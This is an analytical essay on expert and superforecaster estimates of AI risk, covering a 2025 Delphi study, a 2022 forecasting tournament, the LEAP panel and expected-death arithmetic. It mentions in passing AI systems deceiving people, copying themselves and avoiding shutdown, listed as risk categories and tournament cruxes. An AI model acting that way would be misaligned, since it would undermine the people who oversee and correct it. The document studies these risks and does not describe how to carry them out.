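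Researchers' estimates of extinction risk do not appear to have risen as AI has become more capable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, conducted before and after ChatGPT's release, the date by which participants expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. But the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016, and the average fell from 14% to 9%.

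## The 2025 Delphi study of 24 AI risks

In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to judge one list of risks both by severity and by how much each risk worried them. Neither of the large surveys did this. The Delphi results are therefore direct evidence on whether experts worry most about the risks they consider worst.

Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in the study, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Between rounds they saw the group's ratings and other participants' written reasons, with AI-written summaries. The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which draws on 74 earlier frameworks. They range from toxic content and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

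For each risk in their own fields, experts divided 100 points among the five levels of harm twice, once for "business as usual", with no new safeguards specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", with governments and organisations making cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
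|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2 Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

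Separately, experts in every field chose up to three risks from the full list that most concerned them.

### Severity and the chance of catastrophe

To rank the risks, the researchers turned each distribution of points into a single number,

mean severity = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

where p₁ to p₅ are the shares of points given to the five levels. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, the research team's dashboard, gives the example of a risk with shares of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, which has a mean severity of 2.55. These five risks scored highest under business as usual:

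| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 7% |

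"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities of AI systems, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means that developers or states race one another and release unsafe systems. The 7% figure for false information comes from the trade publication PPC Land.

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%. Environmental harm, weapons and cyberattacks, and dangerous capabilities were each at 12%, while power centralization was at 11%, as was the category for inequality and unemployment. All 24 remained at 5% or more.

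The answer format may have raised these figures. Experts divided 100 points among five boxes, so an expert who had no idea what to expect and spread the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%, close to the highest figure in the table. Experts could enter very small numbers, and at least one entered 0.1, but this format made 5% or 10% a much more natural answer than 0.01%.

The researchers didn't ask directly how tractable each risk is, but the difference between the scenarios gives a hint. Experts estimated that mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, but the chance from environmental harm only from 17% (PPC Land's figure) to 12%. Saeri and colleagues caution that the risks with the highest chances also had the most room to fall, and that experts may have imagined different policies. One panellist noticed that their estimates had shifted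 by about five points and asked how much of that was due to a bias towards round numbers.

### Where concern and severity part

| Risk | Place by severity | Place by concern |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Joint 1st | 1st |
| Dangerous capabilities | Joint 1st | Joint 4th |
| Competitive dynamics | Joint 1st | 6th or lower |
| Power centralization | 4th | 2nd |
| False information | 5th | 6th or lower |
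| Disinformation and influence | 6th or lower | 3rd |
| Loss of consensus reality | 6th or lower | Joint 4th |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 20th | 8th |

Three risks are in the top five on both measures. The top five concerns also include both immediate harms, such as disinformation campaigns, and possible catastrophes, such as deaths from an AI-designed pathogen (a weapons risk).

No risk dominated the experts' concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. Each risk would have received 12.5% if experts had picked three of the 24 at random. The percentages for the top five risks are possible with 213 respondents but not with 272, which suggests that they include only people who finished the study. If so, 57 people chose weapons and cyberattacks and 46 chose each of the two risks tied for fourth, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

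A rank correlation would measure how closely the two orders agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones, but Saeri and colleagues published the orders as charts and don't report one. The overreliance result, which they single out, is only limited evidence of a mismatch. If overreliance had moved from 20th to 8th and the other risks had kept their order, the correlation would still be above 0.9. The differences in the top five might not lower it much further. The orders could therefore agree closely, or much less closely if the 16 risks not in the table also changed places.

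Even so, a rise of 12 places needs explaining. The researchers suggest that risks outside experts' own fields stood out more. That is plausible for overreliance, because almost anyone who works on AI has heard of lawyers citing cases that a chatbot invented. But 111 panellists claimed expertise in overreliance, compared with 84 for weapons and 80 for power centralization, so many of them knew the field. A good way to test the suggestion would be to check whether those 111 chose overreliance less often than everyone else. Saeri and colleagues don't report that comparison, although their data are public.

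The written comments better support the study's other explanation, that the severity scale misses things experts care about. Overreliance includes emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties, and none of the scale's ten kinds of harm clearly covers either. One expert deliberately left out probable risks that institutions would soon learn to manage, such as data leaks, and chose overreliance because it "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". This expert was judging by whether the harm could be reversed and how hard it would be to prevent, and much of the damage from overreliance would come after 2030.

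Other experts used different criteria. One considered where extra effort would help most, choosing loss of human agency partly because it would be neglected and the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes might come within five years. Another weighed likelihood against scale, much as in an expected-harm calculation. A third cited immediacy, choosing biased performance, loss of consensus reality, and fraud because they were "already materialising" and needed no speculative breakthroughs. The researchers selected three to five comments per risk for publication, so the comments don't show how common each criterion was.

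The question's wording probably mattered too. Experts named the risks they were most concerned about "causing harm", with no level of harm specified. Overreliance is almost certain to cause some harm, so an expert could reasonably name it as a concern and still give most of its severity points to the lower levels. Small differences in severity can also move a risk many places in the ranking, since the top five are only 0.05 apart.

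### How a five-point scale hides the tail

Dangerous capabilities and false information have almost the same mean severity, at 3.49 and 3.44, but their probabilities of catastrophe are 21.5% and 12.8%. The intervals for these probabilities overlap slightly, but the difference is probably not due to chance.

Mean severity obscures this gap because every step on the scale counts equally. Moving one percentage point from "severe" to "catastrophic" adds 0.01 to the mean, and so does moving one from "substantial" to "severe". More percentage points in the middle of the scale can therefore offset false information's smaller chance of catastrophe.

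Converting the levels to deaths shows how much this matters. The figures below assume a death toll for each level. The shares for the lower four levels are invented, but combined with the panel's figures for catastrophe, they reproduce the panel's mean severities.

| Level | Assumed deaths | Dangerous capabilities | False information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 0 | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Minor | 0 | 12.0% | 10.0% |
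| Substantial | 10 | 33.5% | 39.8% |
| Severe | 10,000 | 28.0% | 34.4% |
| Catastrophic | 1,000,000 | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| **Mean severity** | | **3.49** | **3.44** |
| **Expected deaths** | | **about 218,000** | **about 131,000** |

A 1.5% difference in mean severity corresponds here to a 66% difference in expected deaths. Nearly all the deaths come from the catastrophic level, so the invented shares have little effect on this result.

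The comparison between dangerous capabilities and false information depends heavily on the assumed death tolls. "Severe" covers anything up to 1 million deaths. If a severe outcome killed 500,000 people, dangerous capabilities would cause only 18% more expected deaths than false information. "Catastrophic" has no upper limit. If one in a hundred catastrophes from dangerous capabilities killed a billion people and the rest killed a million, expected deaths would be about 2.4 million, 18 times the figure for false information. The panel's answers can't show which of these assumptions is closest to what the experts had in mind.

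Deaths may also be the wrong unit for measuring harm. One expert defended a high score for false information by arguing that a viral post about a country's trade balance could lead to tariffs worth trillions of dollars. It would be absurd to count that outcome as a million deaths.

Ranking the risks by their chance of catastrophe needs no conversion and changes the top five. False information would drop to seventh or lower, behind environmental harm and misalignment, both at about 17%. Misalignment, the listed risk closest to loss of control, misses the top five on mean severity, possibly because experts who doubt it will happen put most of their points at the bottom of the scale. A policymaker mainly interested in preventing catastrophes should therefore use the catastrophe figures rather than the severity ranking.

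Mean severity on the five-point scale barely reflects very small chances of enormous harm. One expert thought it more than 99.999% likely that the risk to AI systems' own welfare would cause no harm, but that otherwise the suffering could be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. That answer has a mean severity of 1.00.

### What the panel counted as a catastrophe

Some experts reached the top level, "catastrophe", by adding up ordinary losses, so a 10% chance of catastrophe does not necessarily mean a 10% chance of a sudden disaster. One wrote that AI-enabled scams already cost more than $20 billion a year worldwide, which would exceed $100 billion over five years. The Consumer Federation of America's estimate for the United States alone would come to about $32 billion over the same period. Another panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers each lost a year's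 salary of $100,000, the harm would be catastrophic on this scale, even in a future that was good overall.

The finding about 18 of 24 risks therefore partly reflects immediate harms that continue and grow, and doesn't mean that experts see 18 ways for AI to kill a million people by 2030. An expert who ranks fraud first and another who ranks engineered pathogens first could both give their chosen risk a high chance of catastrophe while expecting very different futures.

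The thresholds for catastrophe are uneven, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to them could move individual risks above or below 10%. They concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They also raised the financial threshold from the $10 billion used in a pilot test, because some risks already caused that much damage every year. This change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a severity level.

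Experts also disagreed about what to compare AI with. One asked whether to count all the harm from a biased medical formula, or only the harm beyond what doctors would cause without it. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the announcement by Slattery (2026), *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, raised a broader version of the problem when he asked how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all sources of risk and not only AI. If they hardly changed, experts might be attributing to AI dangers that would exist anyway. War, cybercrime and climate change would threaten people without AI, so this is a serious objection to treating the figures as harm that AI adds.

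### Overlapping risks

An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon fits under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Some other categories are more causes of harm than harms themselves. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that competitive dynamics is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". One panellist gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment.

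This may explain why competitive dynamics tied for first place on severity but missed the top five concerns. Experts who rated it separately could count every disaster that a race might lead to, but when they had only three choices, they could name those disasters directly.

Overlap between risks also affects which concern comes first. Disinformation and influence, chosen by 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality, chosen by 21.6%, both involve falsehoods that damage politics. If the researchers had merged them, between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts would have chosen the combined risk, depending on how many had chosen both. It would have overtaken weapons unless more than three quarters of those who chose loss of consensus reality had also chosen disinformation. But if weapons had been merged with dangerous capabilities, up to 48.4% would have chosen that combined risk. The way the list divided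 risks therefore considerably affected whether the leading concern was an immediate harm or a possible catastrophe.

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against combining the probabilities into one overall figure, because the risks overlap. Treating 18 risks of 10% each as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. If the same few events account for most of the risks, the true figure could be close to the highest single estimate, 21.5%.

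### Who answered, and how accurate they might be

The researchers invited 826 people from their own database or on colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey, so up to 109 of the 272 panellists came through professional networks or nominated themselves. Only nine reported working at a frontier AI company, so the panel included few people who see the most advanced models before release. Many of the paper's 188 authors were also panellists. The answers were anonymous and a separate core team analysed them, which limits the conflict of interest, but people who volunteer to help write a paper on AI risk probably already consider the subject important.

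Letting specialists rate their own fields could also distort the ranking. Only 34 experts claimed knowledge of environmental harm, compared with 125 for misalignment. If people who study data centres' energy use are more pessimistic about their subject than misalignment researchers are about theirs, environmental harm will rank too high. Such a bias could easily reorder risks whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

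The panel has no record of accuracy on questions like these. Saeri and colleagues describe its probabilities as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Their public summary, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is less cautious and states that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. To support this, the paper cites guidelines for American dams, whose engineers can inspect the structure and study past failures. The comparison is a good reason to investigate the AI risks urgently, but it doesn't make the 10% estimate more reliable.

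The panel's forecasts can be checked. Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of risks that reach the catastrophic level, even if the risks overlap. Eighteen risks at 10% or more and six at 5% or more add up to at least 2.1. If governments add no AI-specific safeguards and none of the 24 risks has reached the catastrophic level by September 2030, the panel was probably too pessimistic. Overlap weakens this test, because a few shared causes could produce many catastrophes at once or none at all.

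## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels

The Delphi study's categories overlap so much that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether its forecasts came true. Forecasting tournaments try to avoid this by defining each event precisely and scoring the answers. They also reward accuracy and collect written reasons. A standing panel works similarly but surveys the same people every few weeks or months, so it also records how their opinions change. Both usually compare specialists with superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), mostly on questions that resolve within a few years.

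One common way to score a probability is the Brier score,

score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters can expect to do best by stating what they really believe. But the rule barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare events. If no catastrophe occurs, someone who gave it a 5% chance scores 0.0025 and someone who gave it 0.01% scores almost exactly 0. Ordinary luck on one question about oil prices could easily matter more.

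Feedback on existential risk is also very slow, which is one reason Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, considered ordinary tournaments a poor fit for the subject. A substitute is reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. It produces a score within months, but that score measures agreement rather than accuracy. If everyone makes the same mistake, the person who best predicts that mistake gets the highest score.

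### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The participants were 80 experts in fields relevant to existential risk and 89 superforecasters. The tournament defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

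According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
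|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% die) | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction (under 5,000 left) | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' figures come from only about 30 people. About 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Effective altruists tend to treat AI as a leading existential threat. About half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement about AI probably reflects different general views of how dangerous the world is.

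Hadshar also reports how participants would divide resources among existential risks. They allocated an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and, for an imaginary world that spent nothing on these risks, $50 billion. In surveys before and after the tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share of each, except that after it, superforecasters gave nuclear war the largest share of the $50 billion. They thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as one caused by AI (4% against 2.13%), but still gave AI the largest share of the extra $10,000. Hadshar suggests that they considered AI underfunded. The options didn't include fraud or bias, so these answers don't show whether participants would have taken money from immediate harms.

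### Why nobody changed their mind

The organisers offered prizes for persuasive reasons and had participants discuss their forecasts in teams, but hardly anyone changed their forecast. In the written reasons, sceptics argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would have little incentive to make the effort to kill them. Others replied that an AI system might need to succeed only once. Some expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because of the danger, while others expected them to hand over control because AI would be much more efficient.

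Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. But that pattern would also fit a sincere belief that dangerous AI will arrive around 2045.

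The format may have been partly to blame. In comments on the announcement, participants described teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and replies that took over a week to arrive. One participant had forgotten the subject by the time a reply came.

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with much more discussion. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, worked for eight weeks with eleven "concerned" experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They met on video calls and learned to summarise each other's arguments well, so poor communication can't explain much of what followed.

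At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. Eight weeks later, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Little of this small change came from persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had started getting attention from policymakers and the public after GPT-4.

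An "existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition excludes a permanent loss of control in which large numbers of people survive under the rule of machines.

In its account of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute examined why the two groups disagreed. Both thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the concerned group gave 88%. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group said 2045 and the sceptics said 2450.

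The two groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being. Their estimates were close partly because the question covered a wider range of outcomes, but much of the dispute was evidently about timing. People who agree that AI may eventually do terrible damage can still disagree about whether to spend money on the problem now, if some expect to have four more centuries to prepare.

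The groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

Participants then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average.

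A worked example from the report shows why even a good question settles little. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular alarming result will appear. If it does, the sceptic will raise the estimate to 3.37%, and otherwise lower it to 0.41%. These figures are consistent with the original estimate, because 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% is about 1%. After the alarming result, the sceptic's estimate would still be far below 20%.

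Some sceptics who gave low estimates still considered the risk a high priority. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity, because both were much too high.

### The scores in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst of these groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

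Individual forecasters, however, failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow trends or rare events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what actually happened.

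| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts' forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was nearly twice that of superforecasters, and both forecasts were more than 30 times too high. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made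 them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The two groups' similar overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which one to believe about AI.

If the four AI results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But language models improving faster than expected could explain all four, so it is safer to count them as little more than one surprise. Counted that way, they are two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts.

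### From short-range accuracy to long-range risk

The chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI is roughly

P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI arrives) × P(catastrophe, if it arrives)

and the questions scored so far test only beliefs about the first factor. A follow-up survey after the tournament helps to separate the two. It asked participants to assume that AGI, here meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. A ninefold gap became a sixfold one. Superforecasters who concluded that they had been too slow about AI should therefore raise their estimates, perhaps fourfold, but they would still be well below the experts. Only 23 experts answered, and the definition of extinction had changed slightly, so these ratios are rough.

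The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants had different views on long-term risks, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The test is weak because it used only 38 questions, several of them about climate and weapons, but it does not support the claim that good forecasters have shown AI risk to be low.

Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, seem to point towards lower risk. The five AI experts with the best scores gave a median probability of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all AI experts. However, superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. Their higher scores are therefore at least as much evidence of a close community as of insight into the future.

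More questions will resolve in 2030. Experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists. If no AI catastrophe has happened by 2030, that will be almost no evidence about which group's forecasts are more accurate, because superforecasters gave that outcome a 99.99% chance and experts 99.65%. It would shift the odds toward the superforecasters by about a third of one percent.

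Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur, is easier to establish on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts were generally well calibrated, though they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. They covered periods ranging from hours to years, and nobody has comparable data for forecasts about 2100.

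In some cases, though, an error about the near future changes the estimated risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* describes a panel that didn't expect certain capabilities relevant to biological weapons before 2030, although tests showed that AI models already had some of them. In a memo on the study, the institute reports that the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached certain capabilities. Experts who learned that models had reached them should, on their own reasoning, raise their estimate fivefold. The experts also thought that safeguards on models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders could bring the risk back close to 0.3%.

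### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in mid-2025, is a more current source. It regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

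An early version of that paper incorrectly stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The questionnaire had asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that the two figures can differ even if everyone reasons perfectly. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The best answer to the question is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%.

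The institute corrected the wording. It defended the question, arguing that forecasters can be scored against the panel's vote, whereas people may never agree on how fast progress was. It also maintained that the report's main findings still held. But at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so it isn't clear what the 23% measures. This matters for catastrophic risk because the panel later gave separate estimates for slow and rapid progress, and combining them requires a probability for each scenario.

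Panellists have since raised their forecasts of AI's impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in mid-2025 and spring 2026 to the same question about AI's impact by 2040. On a ten-point scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

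AI has advanced faster than forecasters expected. In the spring 2026 survey, they estimated the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The groups' medians were between 3 and 4 hours, and METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several sets of forecasts with outcomes and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most. Todd is a member of the panel and counts his own forecasts among the failures. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

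### The panel's forecasts of harm

Wave 9 of the panel, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about harms of very different sizes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts thought that such an event, if it occurs, has a 50% chance of happening by 2035. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

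For an AI-related catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median expert's answers depended strongly on how fast AI progresses:

| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports medians of 0.3%, 2% and 5% when the question set no condition on progress.

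These answers partly address Vasco Grilo's objection to the Delphi study, that experts might blame AI for dangers that would exist anyway. The LEAP panel also gave probabilities for a catastrophe from any cause, and the median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk this century to AI if progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid. Some panellists thought AI was so entangled with every other danger that they found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Part of that 67% may therefore be risk that would exist without AI.

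### Expected deaths

About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a catastrophe on this definition would kill at least 830 million. Multiplying by the experts' medians for 2050 gives

1% × 830 million = 8.3 million expected deaths if progress is slow

5% × 830 million = 41.5 million expected deaths if progress is rapid

The catastrophe accounts for far more expected deaths, even though the smaller event is much more probable. At its threshold of 50 deaths, the smaller event contributes only 31 expected deaths (0.62 × 50). It could kill many more people or happen repeatedly, but to match the catastrophe's expected toll even in the slow scenario, AI-driven events of this kind would have to kill an average of 13 million people each time the 62% forecast came true.

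The panel also forecast an immediate harm, cybercrime. Losses reported to the FBI, whether or not AI was involved, were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert expected $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. If a death is valued at $10 million, a round figure similar to those US regulators use, $70 billion is equivalent to 7,000 deaths. The catastrophe's expected toll in the rapid scenario, spread over the years to 2050, is about 1.7 million deaths a year. The comparison omits unreported crime and most of the world, but even losses a hundred times as large would be equivalent to fewer deaths than the catastrophe's expected annual toll.

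A decision about how fast to develop AI depends on its expected benefits as well as the deaths it might cause. Wave 10, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, asked about benefits and included no new catastrophe forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill about 1.1 million fewer people in 2050 if progress is rapid than if it is slow. The extra catastrophe risk in the rapid scenario amounts to at least 1.4 million expected deaths a year. The two figures are close, but the catastrophe figure is a minimum, and rapid progress may not save as many lives in the years before 2050.

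### How fragile the calculation is

Calculating expected harm for the whole panel requires the average probability, but LEAP's headline figures are medians. Imagine 100 experts, of whom 45 say 0.1%, 45 say 1% and 10 say 30%. The median is 1%, but the average is 3.5%, which implies at least 29 million expected deaths, compared with 8.3 million using the median. If the last 10 said 2% instead, the median would still be 1%, but the average would fall to 0.7% and expected deaths to under 6 million. In Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, the average estimate of extinction from AI was more than three times the median.

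The death toll is also uncertain, since "more than 10%" of people could mean everyone. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2050 was about a fifth of their median for catastrophe. If a fifth of catastrophes killed everyone and the rest killed exactly 10% of people, a 1% chance of catastrophe would mean about 25 million expected deaths, three times the minimum.

The choice of forecasters makes a larger difference:

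| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2050 | Minimum expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Five tournament experts best at predicting others (2022) | 0.5% | 4.2 million |
| Tournament superforecasters (2022) | 0.73% | 6.1 million |
| Tournament AI experts (2022) | 5% | 41.5 million |
| LEAP experts, no condition on progress (2026) | 2% | 16.6 million |
| Four AI models, median (September 2026) | 6% | 49.8 million |

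The last row comes from the institute's new dashboard, which collects forecasts from leading AI models. Individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that how far this success extends to other kinds of questions is still unknown. The models were presumably also trained on what human experts say about AI risk, so their agreement with the more worried experts is not independent evidence. The Delphi panel's figures were higher still, but its threshold for a catastrophe was much lower.

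The estimates in the table differ by a factor of twelve, so any particular death toll is hard to defend, but the order of the risks is more stable. If, hypothetically, AI systems already in use killed 10,000 people a year until 2050, the catastrophe would still have the larger expected death toll at any probability above about 0.03%. The tournament's superforecasters gave a probability almost 25 times as high. Present harms would rank higher on deaths alone only if all these groups overestimated the risk of catastrophe by a wide margin. That is possible, because the groups answered similar questions and could share the same bias. In the tournament team's test on the public, the answer format could change estimates of extinction risk by much more than a factor of 25.

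## Experiments on vividness, question format and competition for concern

The probabilities behind those death tolls are people's answers to questions, and a vivid example or a different answer scale can change them. Surveys record only the final number, so they can't show how much these influences matter. Researchers can measure this in experiments by giving randomly chosen groups different stories, lists or scales and comparing the results. Most participants have been students or members of the public, a few were professionals in other fields, and hardly any were AI experts.

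### Dramatic and undramatic deaths

In Lichtenstein and colleagues' 1978 study, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, none of them experts on mortality, judged how often 41 causes of death killed Americans. Some participants learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and then estimated deaths from each of the other 40 causes. Others compared two causes at a time.

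Slovic and colleagues report that people generally knew which causes of death were the most and least common, but thought accidents killed as many people as diseases. Diseases killed about 15 times as many.

| Cause | Deaths a year | Participants' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 183 |
| Tornadoes | 99 | 564 |
| Lightning | 107 | 91 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 5,582 |
| Emphysema | 21,730 | 2,848 |
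| Diabetes | 38,950 | 1,476 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 7,109 |

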